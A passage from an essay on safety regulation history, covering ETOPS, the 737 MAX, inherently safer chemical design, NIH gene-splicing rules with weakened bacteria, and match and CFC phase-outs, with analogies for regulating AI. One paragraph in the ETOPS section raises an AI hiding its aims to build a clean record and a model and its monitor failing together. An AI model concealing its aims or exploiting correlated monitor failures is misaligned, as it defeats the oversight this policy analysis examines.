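An ETOPS approval covers much more than the engine shutdown rate. Airlines avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same visit, and the cargo hold's fire-suppression system must last long enough for the aircraft to reach an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) treats fuel exhaustion as a separate hazard from engine reliability. A cargo fire is just as dangerous on aircraft with three or four engines, and the FAA also extended the rules to passenger aircraft of this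 kind when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport.

### Giving up a preference as evidence came in

Regulators could relax the sixty-minute rule safely because flights under the rule provided evidence of how reliable twins were. Every hour a twin flew near an airport added to its engines' service record, and an engine shutdown there was much less dangerous than one in mid-ocean. At first, regulators wanted 12 to 24 months of reliable service before granting longer limits.

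Boeing asked for faster approval of the 777, and the FAA cleared the aircraft for 180 minutes on the day of delivery. European regulators were more cautious and held their airlines to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The FAA relied more on testing and backup equipment than on experience from passenger flights, so it changed its standard of evidence as well as the limit.

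A regulator could treat less readable kinds of AI in a similar way, allowing them first in uses where a failure would do little harm. But an engine failure is obvious, whereas an AI system that conceals its aims could build up a clean record. A model and its monitor also may not fail independently. If a developer trains them on similar data, both may go wrong on the same case, and multiplying their separate failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

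### Modifying an old type: the 737 MAX

Certification can also keep an old design in production. A new type must meet all current standards, but the FAA often lets unchanged parts of a modified aircraft meet older ones. Airlines also save money if pilots can switch to the modified version without simulator training.

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967 and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount higher and further forward because the 737 sits close to the ground. The engines tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down, partly to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

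The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of that deception, pilots' manuals and training materials didn't mention the system.

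The savings from staying close to the old 737 gave Boeing a reason to correct the handling with software and to make the change look small, although an entirely new aircraft could also have had badly designed software.

In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. This would have affected two further versions of the MAX. Boeing argued that giving them a different cockpit from other 737s could itself confuse pilots. In December 2022 Congress lifted the deadline for the two versions, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

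## Duties to consider a safer process: chemical plants

An aviation regulator can refuse to approve an aircraft, but American regulators rarely approve or forbid the process inside a chemical plant. Some instead require companies to study safer ways of making the same product, and a few also require them to adopt the safer way if it is feasible. The first American rule of this kind took effect in 1999.

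### What you don't have can't leak

The idea behind these rules comes from Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British company ICI. In a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", Kletz argued that companies should eliminate hazards where they can, instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them, according to Chemical Engineering Progress (2012). Removing a tank of toxic liquid, for example, removes the need for alarms, shut-off valves and trained staff to manage it, all of which can fail.

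Engineers call this approach inherently safer design. The Chemical Engineer quotes Kletz's definition, "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment", and applies the idea to the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. The plant kept cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, under pressure and above its normal boiling point, so it turned to vapour as soon as it escaped. The explosion would have done much less damage if the liquid had been cooler or the control room further away.

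Kletz's approach has four methods, including minimising and substituting. Minimising means keeping less of the dangerous substance. One New Jersey company did this by replacing its bulk store of acetylene with equipment that makes the gas on site, according to the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary* (2010). Substituting means using something less dangerous, as two New Jersey water works did when they replaced chlorine with bleach.

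Moderating means using the same substance in a milder form. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), gives the example of ammonia. Pure ammonia vaporises quickly when it leaks and forms a toxic cloud, but a 19 percent solution in water does not boil at ordinary temperatures. Simplifying means removing complexity that makes mistakes more likely. Several food companies in New Jersey did this by taking unnecessary pipes and equipment out of their refrigeration systems.

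### Bhopal and its sister plant

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate, which the plant made in one step and used up in a later one. Chemical Processing's *Trevor Kletz and Inherent Safety* describes storing it as convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as soon as it was made, the worst leak would have been "a few kilograms from a broken pipe" instead of a hundred tons from a tank.

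Most estimates of the leak are nearer 40 tonnes. Expecting a leak of only a few kilograms is optimistic unless workers can stop the process at once. Suppose a plant makes and uses one tonne an hour, and the connecting pipe holds 30 seconds' worth, or about 8 kilograms. If the pipe breaks and workers take ten minutes to stop production, about 170 more kilograms will escape. That could still kill people nearby, but it is less than half a percent of 40 tonnes.

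Many companies reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates within a year of the disaster, before any American rule required them to consider doing so.

A plant at Institute, West Virginia, which had the same owner as the Bhopal plant in 1984, kept storing methyl isocyanate after the Bhopal disaster. Bayer owned it by August 2008, when an explosion in a unit near one of the storage tanks killed two workers. Bayer then cut its stock of the chemical by about 80 percent, and in 2011 it stopped making it there. Safety was only part of the reason. Bayer was already planning to stop making the pesticides that needed methyl isocyanate, and residents had sued to stop it from restarting production.

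The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the case in 2012. It found that Bayer and the earlier owners had considered other ways to make the pesticides, but that each had drawbacks. It also found that the chemical industry had no common method for deciding which process is inherently safer.

Federal investigators of the 2008 explosion recommended that local regulators copy the audits used in Contra Costa County, California, according to Contra Costa Health Services' *Industrial Safety Ordinance Annual Performance Review and Evaluation Report* (2021).

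### What the rules require

Contra Costa County, north-east of San Francisco, has several oil refineries and had a series of serious accidents in the 1990s. According to *Regulating Inherent Safety*, a conference presentation, the county was the first American jurisdiction to require companies to review inherently safer designs and make changes as a result.

Contra Costa County's current *Chapter 450-8* requires companies to review each existing process every five years. They must also conduct a review when they design a new process or propose a major change that could cause a serious accident. They must adopt each safer system they identify "to the greatest extent feasible". A company that declines must convince county officials that the change is not feasible, and it cannot rely only on lower profits or higher costs.

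In October 2017, California adopted rules for all its refineries, based on the county's rules. New Jersey's 2008 rules cover many more kinds of facility, including water works and food warehouses, but leave the final decision to the company. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the federal rules and has changed them three times since the start of 2017.

| Rule, strongest first | Who must assess | What counts as feasible | Must the company adopt the safer design? |
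|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa County | Refineries and chemical plants | Achievable in a reasonable time, given economic, environmental, legal, social and technological factors | Yes, as far as feasible |
| California, 2017 | Refineries | Nearly the same as in Contra Costa | Yes, as far as feasible |
| Federal, 2024 | Refineries and chemical plants with the most strictly regulated processes | Similar factors, including any risk moved elsewhere | Some plants must adopt at least one safety measure, but it need not be a safer design |
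| New Jersey, 2008 | All facilities with listed toxic substances above a set amount | Similar factors, including cost | No |
| Federal, 2017 | Refineries, chemical plants and paper mills | Similar factors, including cost | No |
| Federal, 2019 | Nobody | No test | No |

The 2024 federal rule requires action only from plants that are close to another refinery or chemical plant, have had a recent accident, or use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol. Even these plants can choose a passive measure, such as a wall around a tank, or a combination of alarms and procedures that gives as much protection.

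### The federal rule in December 2026

The federal duty has changed with each president. The Obama administration issued the first version a week before it left office in January 2017, and the Trump administration repealed it in December 2019. The Biden administration restored and expanded it in March 2024.

In February 2026, the second Trump administration proposed removing most of the duty again. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* explains that refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to analyse or adopt safer alternatives for existing processes. Companies would still have to analyse safer alternatives for new processes in the most strictly regulated class, according to Williams Mullen's *EPA's Proposal to Change the Clean Air Act Risk Management Program Rule*.

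Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), published in August, expected a final rule before the end of the year. EPA had not issued one by early December, so the 2024 rule was still law. That rule had made little difference so far, because companies have until May 2027 to complete their analyses. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that most of the lawsuits over the successive rules are pending but dormant.

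EPA estimates that its proposal would save companies about $240 million a year. It also argues that there are no specific data showing that some of the requirements reduce accidents. Such data could hardly exist for the duty to assess, because the 2019 repeal came before companies had to complete their first analyses, and the 2026 proposal came more than a year before the new deadline. The federal government also repealed its rule on electronic train brakes before the benefits could become clear.

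Contra Costa's ordinance has lasted much longer and become stricter. One likely reason is that the county's elected supervisors answer to people who live beside the refineries.

### What companies in New Jersey changed

New Jersey has published results for two rounds of assessments. The second comes from its *Inherently Safer Technology (IST) Implementation Summary/Update* (2022).

| Type of facility | Reports, 2008–10 | Made or planned a change | Reports, 2016–21 | Made or planned a change |
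|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 41 | 18 | 27 | 16 |
| Food (ammonia refrigeration) | 14 | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Water and wastewater | 13 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Power | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Refinery | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Other | 7 | 4 | 34 | 12 |
| Total | 85 | 41 (48%) | 91 | 37 (41%) |

Nearly half the facilities voluntarily changed something, but few changed the basic process. In the first round, only the two water works that switched to bleach stopped using the hazardous substance altogether, and in the second round no facility did. Most of the measures were improvements such as leak detectors, automatic shut-off valves and better alarms. The state also counted warning labels and a closed-circuit television system. Under Kletz's definition, these measures are added-on protection rather than inherently safer design.

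A New Jersey refinery that used hydrogen fluoride complied without changing its process. It identified two safer substitutes, sulfuric acid and a modified form of hydrogen fluoride that spreads less easily through the air. It rejected both as too expensive, although refineries in California and other states were already using the modified form. New Jersey's rules allowed this, but Contra Costa's would have required a better reason than cost.

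These figures could understate the effect of the assessments. New Jersey had regulated many of the facilities for 20 years before the first round, and those facilities had already made the easier changes. A facility that gives up its hazardous substance can also leave the programme, as the two water works did, so the facilities that remain tend to be those that find it hardest to switch. The figures could also overstate the effect, because companies reported their own changes, included some they had only scheduled, and might have made many of them without the assessments.

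A legal duty to adopt safer designs has produced a broadly similar pattern in Contra Costa. In the 2021 report, two of the six facilities under the county ordinance had made no new inherently safer changes in the past year. The other four reported about 35 changes, about six of which eliminated a hazard. Nearly all the rest were passive measures, which reduce a hazard through equipment design without any device having to operate.

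The county also reports that major accidents have become less severe since 1999, and gives the ordinance much of the credit. But three other safety programmes with similar requirements cover the same plants, so it is hard to separate the ordinance's effect from theirs.

### A completed checklist and a corroded pipe

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and the leaking fuel caught fire. About 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The city had an ordinance almost identical to Contra Costa County's, and county inspectors enforced it.

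Chevron's staff had known about the danger for years. In 2002 an inspector found that part of the pipe had lost a third of its thickness, and recommended replacing the line with steel containing more chromium, which would resist corrosion better. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Interim Investigation Report* (2013) counts at least six recommendations in ten years to inspect the line more closely or upgrade it. In 2007 Chevron replaced one section with better steel, but not the section that later broke.

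Chevron had also completed the required review of safer designs in 2009. Its *Inherently Safer Systems Review* is a nine-page checklist with more than 60 questions. When asked about using less hazardous raw materials in a unit that processes crude oil, the company answered that the raw materials were "of minimal hazard". When asked about corrosion-resistant materials, it wrote that the existing pipes had thick enough walls. The review produced three recommendations, each beginning with "consider", and none concerned the steel in the pipes.

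County inspectors audited the refinery in 2011 and approved its approach. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, called the checklist a "check-the-box" exercise. It also blamed the wording of the ordinances, which required companies to "consider" safer systems but not to provide evidence when they said their existing designs were already safe enough.

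In 2014 the county changed its ordinance to require reviews of existing processes every five years, and companies now have to give reasons for their conclusions. A rule requiring AI firms to publish assessments of their architectures could produce equally empty answers unless someone checked the reasoning.

In the Chevron case, the company's specialists had already identified a better material, which shows that a lack of analysis is not always the problem. A stronger duty to assess might have forced managers to explain why they rejected the material, but only a duty to adopt could have made them install it.

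### Chlorine, bleach and the objections from industry

Washington's Blue Plains wastewater plant made a more fundamental change, though no rule required it to consider a safer process. The plant disinfected water with chlorine, which arrived in railway tank cars and, if released, could have formed a deadly cloud over the city. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, managers feared that terrorists might target the tank cars, so they brought forward a planned switch to bleach and completed it within months. Fear of a particular disaster changed the process faster than any of the assessment rules has, as it did with the stocks of intermediates after Bhopal.

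Industry critics object that such changes can move a risk elsewhere. Manufacturers usually make bleach from chlorine, so a water works that switches from chlorine to bleach may increase the amount of chlorine at a factory in another town. A plant that stores less of a hazardous chemical may need more deliveries. Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety* notes that shrinking a process can require higher pressures or temperatures. In New Jersey, food companies kept using ammonia as a refrigerant partly because some alternatives damage the ozone layer or warm the climate, while carbon dioxide systems run at higher pressure and can suffocate workers.

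These are good reasons to compare the risks before switching, as an assessment does. The 2024 federal rule directs companies to take transferred risks into account. Moving a risk can also be worthwhile, because a few bleach factories far from any town would endanger fewer people than tank cars of chlorine in many cities.

Another objection is that there is no agreed measure of inherent safety. The Chemical Safety Board accepts that one technology can be safer than another only with respect to a particular hazard. Stainless steel, for example, resists sulfur corrosion, but chlorides can crack it. Chevron's El Segundo refinery used it for part of the line corresponding to the one that broke at Richmond, where managers rejected it because of the risk of cracking. Without an agreed measure, a government would struggle to write a performance rule for inherent safety, which helps explain why several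 governments have required companies to assess their designs instead.

Companies also say that regulators should not second-guess engineers who know the plant. But even Contra Costa's ordinance lets the company choose a design first, and officials step in when it declines a safer one. At Richmond, managers planning a maintenance shutdown, not the regulator, overruled the engineers.

The objection is stronger when inspectors lack the expertise to judge a company's reasons. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Wake of Chevron 2012 Pipe Rupture and Fire in Bay Area* describes the board's later proposal to require refineries to submit a detailed safety argument to inspectors as well trained and experienced as the companies' own staff. For each audit, Contra Costa already sends four or five engineers to a plant for about four weeks. In the 2019–20 financial year, it charged companies $585,721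 to administer the ordinance, a small expense for an oil refinery.

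## Conditions on research funding: weakened bacteria in gene-splicing experiments

California needed the force of law for its refinery rules because they applied to companies spending their own money. A government that pays for work can instead set conditions on the funding. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of biomedical research, told scientists it would support many gene-splicing experiments only if they used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Less than three years later, the NIH greatly eased its containment rules.

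### Why scientists were afraid of their own experiments

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. Researchers use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and join it to a piece of DNA from another organism. They put the new ring into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

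The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so people worried that an altered strain might escape, settle there and produce a toxin or a hormone. Animal DNA might also carry hidden viruses, including some that cause cancer.

These dangers were speculative. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) stated that there was no known case of the technique creating a hazardous organism. Foreign genes also tend to slow a bacterium's growth. NIH calculated that a strain growing 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival would fall from 90 percent of the population to one cell in a million within about 200 generations, which could take little more than a week. But a beneficial gene, such as one for antibiotic resistance, could make the strain more common instead.

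The scientists doing this research raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 people, including 16 members of the press and four lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them.

Scientists at the Asilomar Conference agreed that most gene-splicing work could go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, with the strictest precautions at the start. The conference statement ranked biological barriers as the most important protection, but said researchers should test "disarmed" bacteria rigorously before relying on them. No such strain was ready. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed one at the meeting and volunteered to build it.

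### Two scales of containment

The 1976 guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good laboratory practice, and P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building. P4 required an isolated facility designed for maximum containment.

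The biological scale had three levels. EK1 was ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that do not spread easily. EK2 was a deliberately weakened version that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

Every experiment needed a level from each scale, so that if one barrier failed, the other might hold. The table gives some of the requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers inserted a mixture of fragments from all of an organism's DNA.

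| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Adult tissue from humans or other primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Adult tissue from cold-blooded vertebrates without a potent toxin | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants without dangerous products or germs | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

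Researchers could drop one level on either scale if they first purified the DNA to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. For bird DNA, they could then use P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. The rules also allowed them to use a weaker bacterium instead of a more secure building for primate DNA, but no EK3 system existed in January 1977, so these shotgun experiments had to take place in one of the few P4 laboratories. NIH banned some experiments, including those with genes for botulinum toxin and any deliberate release of altered organisms.

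Some people wanted NIH to ban *E. coli* as a host because its relatives live in the human gut. NIH encouraged work on alternatives such as *Bacillus subtilis*, which does not live in people, but refused to set a deadline for the switch. Scientists had studied the K-12 strain of *E. coli* more intensively than any other organism, and NIH thought this knowledge made it safer than the alternatives. NIH therefore kept the dominant organism but required a safer version of it. In Arthur's model, learning about a technology is one source of increasing returns.

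### How Curtiss disabled χ1776

Curtiss called the new strain χ1776 (chi 1776). His patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, explains what each defect did. The central defect left the strain unable to make diaminopimelic acid (DAP), a building block of the bacterial cell wall. In the laboratory, researchers add DAP to the strain's food. A cell growing without it cannot build a proper wall, so it bursts.

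The first version with this defect still grew in some broths without added DAP and survived passing through a rat's intestine. Curtiss found that strains able to make colanic acid could survive without DAP, so he deleted genes they needed to make the acid. The deletion also made the cells more sensitive to ultraviolet light.

Even then, some of the bacteria came out of the rat alive. Lack of DAP kills only growing cells, and the six hours the bacteria took to pass through the animal was too short to kill them all. Two later steps in building the strain introduced mutations, apparently as by-products, that altered the outer membrane. These mutations made even cells that weren't growing sensitive to bile in the gut and to detergents, which are common in waste water.

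χ1776 also needed thymine or thymidine to make DNA. Without either, a growing cell dies and its DNA begins to break down, which could destroy the inserted gene as well as the bacterium. Curtiss made one addition for tracking, resistance to a drug called nalidixic acid. Such resistance is rare in nature, so researchers could spread rat droppings on a plate containing the drug and look for the strain among all the other gut bacteria.

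In the feeding tests, rats given an ordinary K-12 strain excreted between 1 million and 100 million of the bacteria per tenth of a gram of droppings for the first day or two. χ1776 did not survive passage through the rats' guts, and neither did several of its mutants, including one that had regained part of its resistance to bile.

Curtiss also ran more than 500 mating experiments, because a dying bacterium might still pass its foreign DNA to a healthy one. χ1776 would normally have to pick up a second plasmid to enable this transfer. It took up one such plasmid in about one mating in ten and others in fewer than one in a billion. One plasmid entered χ1776 about twice as easily as it had entered an ancestor of the strain. These tests used conditions that favoured mating, and transfers were about 10,000 times rarer when the bacteria were as sparse as *E. coli* are in the gut.

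### One in 100 million

To qualify as EK2, a strain and its plasmid could have no more than a one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$) chance of preserving the inserted DNA in a natural environment. If $N$ bacteria escape, the expected number that survive with the DNA is then at most

$$N \times 10^{-8}$$

Under the limit, a worker who accidentally swallows 1,000 cells has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of carrying a survivor. But a millilitre of dense χ1776 culture contains up to 800 million cells, so the limit would allow eight survivors in a millilitre and 80,000 in ten litres. The calculation also assumes that cells die at the same rate in large and small spills. Curtiss found that lack of DAP killed very few cells when they were tightly packed, so a large spill could be worse than the calculation suggests. Physical containment was therefore still necessary, and NIH limited experiments with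 DNA known to make harmful products to ten litres.

The survival limit was a performance rule, since NIH did not specify which defects a strain had to have. It also did not set a standard test, because it considered the science too new. An advisory committee judged the data for each strain, and NIH's director certified the strains that passed. By January 1977, NIH had certified one weakened virus and χ1776 with either of two plasmids.

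### The cost of working with a weak strain

NIH had warned that bacteria this weak might struggle even in the laboratory. χ1776 took 50 to 60 minutes to double in a rich broth, compared with about 42 for one of its ancestors. Ordinary fluorescent light could also kill it. In a test to see whether laboratories should use dim or yellow lamps, only 0.07 percent of χ1776 survived, compared with 6 percent of an earlier strain. Traces of the detergent that researchers used to extract DNA could spoil attempts to insert that DNA into the strain.

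The fragile cells had some advantages, since researchers could break them open gently to recover DNA. *Safety by design* reports that even industry adopted χ1776 for a time, but that laboratories eventually gave it up for strains that were easier to use. Scientists had accepted the inconvenience while the rules gave them a reason to.

### Why scientists complied

The guidelines had no force of law. At first they bound only research supported by NIH, but other federal agencies agreed to require them too (Congressional Research Service, 1982). By January 1977, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense were among the agencies applying them to their own grants, so scientists had few sources of federal money for this work that did not require following the guidelines.

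Applicants had to estimate an experiment's hazard, describe its containment and certify that their facilities were suitable. Each institution needed a biohazard committee to inspect equipment, and the scientists who reviewed grant applications also checked the safety plans. But day to day, NIH relied on the researcher in charge of each experiment. It also asked scientists to describe their containment in published papers, where colleagues in a small field could notice a lapse.

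Scientists also feared that politicians would write stricter rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, a newspaper cover warning of "BIOHAZARDS AT HARVARD" in June 1976 helped start months of controversy in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A year later, Congress and several states were considering laws, and 137 of the 160 scientists at a conference on nucleic acids signed a letter warning that new regulation could severely hold back their research. In *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, Fornell (1977), a university patent administrator, wanted the federal health department to oversee the work rather than a new safety commission proposed by Senator Edward Kennedy. By complying with NIH's rules, scientists could argue that no law was needed.

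### What private companies did

Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore the guidelines. Chemical & Engineering News reported in July 1977 that probably fewer than a dozen were working with recombinant DNA or had definite plans to. Every company the magazine contacted said it was complying voluntarily. Abbott Laboratories planned to use Curtiss's strain in some of its experiments, and General Electric was trying to develop a host safer than *E. coli*.

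Drug companies were used to federal inspection and to handling bacteria known to cause disease, so the added burden was small. They also expected Congress to regulate them soon. But their compliance was largely self-reported. Companies objected to safety committees with outside members, who might reveal their research plans to competitors or endanger their patents. An Abbott manager said that the guidelines were easy to meet and that most of the time and money went into documenting compliance.

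Grant conditions would have much less influence over AI. Private companies build the leading models, largely with private money, so requiring readable reasoning in publicly funded research would leave out most of the developers that matter.

### The requirement fades

NIH's advisory committee proposed looser rules in June 1977. It cited experiments in which researchers failed to make K-12 cause disease even after giving it genes for known toxins and other harmful traits. Other results confirmed that foreign DNA tends to make bacteria less fit. Curtiss, too, came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for less strict containment, according to the National Library of Medicine.

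The revised guidelines of January 1979 greatly eased the requirements for K-12, as the National Library of Medicine's *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary* records. Today NIH exempts most laboratory experiments with K-12 and recommends the lowest biosafety level for them, according to the University of Utah's *Fact Sheet*. *E. coli K12 as part of biol. safety measure* (2021) notes that strains derived from K-12 have counted as a safety measure in Germany since 1978.

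The rules were probably too cautious about K-12, and they made some of the most medically interesting experiments, those with human DNA, the hardest to do. But nobody could have been confident in 1976 that the rules were too cautious. The scientists at Asilomar had planned to relax the precautions as they learned more, much as regulators did with twin-engine aircraft. Researchers tried to make K-12 dangerous and failed, which was better evidence for relaxing the precautions than a few years without an accident. Such tests would also be a useful standard for relaxing precautions on AI.

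It is harder to credit χ1776 with preventing any harm. If ordinary K-12 was already safe, a weaker version added little protection. Its main benefit may have been political, since it let research continue while scientists and the public were still unsure of the risks.

### Scientists as judges in their own case

Critics thought scientists had too much say in the rules. Of the 14 members of NIH's advisory committee in July 1976, 13 were scientists or doctors, and the other was a professor of public affairs. Curtiss served on the committee while building, and seeking to patent, the kind of strain it evaluated. NIH both funded and regulated the research.

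Grist quotes the transcript of a meeting at which scientists discussed how to test the risks. One argued that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology." These remarks are good evidence that some scientists wanted a test that would reassure the public, which is a reason to prefer tests designed by people with less at stake. They do not show that K-12 was dangerous, and the strain is now used routinely in laboratories worldwide.

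Outsiders had some influence. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 and consulted people from law, ethics and consumer affairs. After commentators questioned the rules for cold-blooded animals, the committee required stricter containment for species that produce potent toxins. But the public could only comment, and the NIH director made the final decision.

### From weakened bacteria to mirror bacteria

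Biologists still use Curtiss's approach. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* describes χ1776 as the first *E. coli* strain made dependent on added nutrients for safety, and reports that in some later systems escape was too rare to detect. The company Synlogic made its bacterial medicines dependent on DAP, according to *Systems and synthetic biology-driven engineering of live bacterial therapeutics*. Other researchers have altered the genetic code of *E. coli* so that the bacterium needs an amino acid not found in nature, as *Engineered Escherichia coli as a microbial cell factory for intracellular protein delivery* explains. *Safety Aspects of Genetically Modified Lactic Acid Bacteria* still cites NIH's old survival limit, an escape rate below one in 100 million, as acceptable.

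In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that this approach would not be enough for mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect it. The group, which included researchers who had worked towards mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in containment, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Scientists also discussed mirror life in February 2025, when they returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting.

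A weakened strain makes sense when a few survivors would do limited damage. If a single survivor could multiply without natural enemies, a survival rate of one in 100 million might be far too high. Anyone who learned to build a weakened mirror bacterium would also know most of what they needed to build a robust one. Like the 1976 guidelines, a refusal to fund the work would not bind a company or a wealthy donor willing to pay for it.

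## International phase-outs: phosphorus matches and CFCs

The NIH could require weakened bacteria because it funded the experiments. No government has similar power over companies in other countries, and a country that bans a dangerous product may lose business to foreign rivals that still make it. Governments overcame this problem in the early twentieth century with white phosphorus matches, and again after 1987 with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were damaging the ozone layer.

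### Phossy jaw and the safer match

Most nineteenth-century matches that lit on any rough surface contained white phosphorus. Factory workers dipped wooden sticks into the heated phosphorus mixture and breathed in the vapour. After some years, a few developed "phossy jaw", in which part of the jawbone died. In 1845 a doctor in Vienna described nine cases, five of them fatal.

Chemists soon found that red phosphorus, another form of the same element, was far less poisonous. *Phosphor-Necrosis*, a medical note of 1865, said there was no longer any reason to allow white phosphorus. But red phosphorus matches generally lit only on a prepared strip on the box, and many customers wanted a match they could strike on a wall or a boot. The Salvation Army opened a factory in London in 1891 that made the safer matches and paid about twice the usual wage. Bryant and May, a large match company, bought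 the factory ten years later.

*A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (Devlin, 2023) cites a report to Parliament that counted 36 cases of phossy jaw among 3,134 British phosphorus workers between 1894 and 1897. The true number was probably higher, because companies hid cases. A court fined Bryant and May for failing to report 17 cases, and the fine and costs came to £25 9s, about 30 shillings per case. The government preferred better working conditions to a ban, partly because it feared losing the export trade to unregulated competitors.

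In 1898 two French chemists patented a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide, which lit on any surface and did not cause phossy jaw, as white phosphorus did. Manufacturers could now stop using white phosphorus and still sell the kind of match their customers liked.

### The 1906 convention and the American tax

Finland banned white phosphorus matches in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, but most countries waited. In 1906 seven countries signed a convention in Berne, Switzerland, that prohibited making, importing or selling the matches. Because of the import ban, manufacturers that switched from white phosphorus would not have to compete with cheaper white phosphorus matches at home, although they could still lose sales in countries outside the convention.

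Britain passed its own ban in 1908 and then joined the convention. According to Verdragenbank's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, a Dutch government record of the treaty, Canada joined in 1914, Austria in 1921 and China in 1923, and the convention took effect in each country five years after it joined. The convention probably deserves only part of the credit for ending the use of white phosphorus, since Bryant and May had announced in 1901, five years before the signing, that it would stop using it.

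In the United States, the Diamond Match Company owned the patent rights to the sesquisulfide match, so its rivals kept using white phosphorus. *Annotations* (1911), in the British journal The Hospital, reports that Diamond gave up those rights after a personal appeal from President Taft. The manufacturer of the standard railroad coupler had made a similar concession in 1888.

The United States never joined the convention. Many in Congress doubted that the Constitution let them ban a product made and sold within one state, so they taxed the matches instead. A law of April 1912 imposed a tax of 2 cents per 100 white phosphorus matches from July 1913, which added 10 cents to a box of 500 and made them unsaleable. Manufacturers had to register, post bonds and put tax stamps on their matches, as *White Phosphorus Matches*, a later edition of the tax rules, sets out. The law also banned imports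 and exports. Inspectors could test a match for white phosphorus, so they did not have to observe how foreign factories made it. The Bureau of Labor's *List of Industrial Poisons* (1912) gives most of the credit for the law to the American Association for Labor Legislation, a reform group that had campaigned for it.

### A refrigerant chosen for safety

Early household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride. All three are toxic, and ammonia and methyl chloride can also burn. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, identified CFCs as a replacement. At a public demonstration in 1930, he inhaled a CFC and blew out a candle with it to show that the gas was neither very poisonous nor flammable. General Motors and DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning fluids.

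CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, they last for decades in the air and drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chlorine they released would destroy ozone, which protects living things from that light. In the simplest version, the reactions are

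$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Midgley and General Motors had tested for the dangers they knew about, and nobody in 1930 had reason to suspect that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, the choice of CFCs was a second-degree mistake. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, the loss now known as the ozone hole.

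### The parts of the Montreal Protocol

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It combined several measures, each addressing a different reason a country might stay out or cheat.

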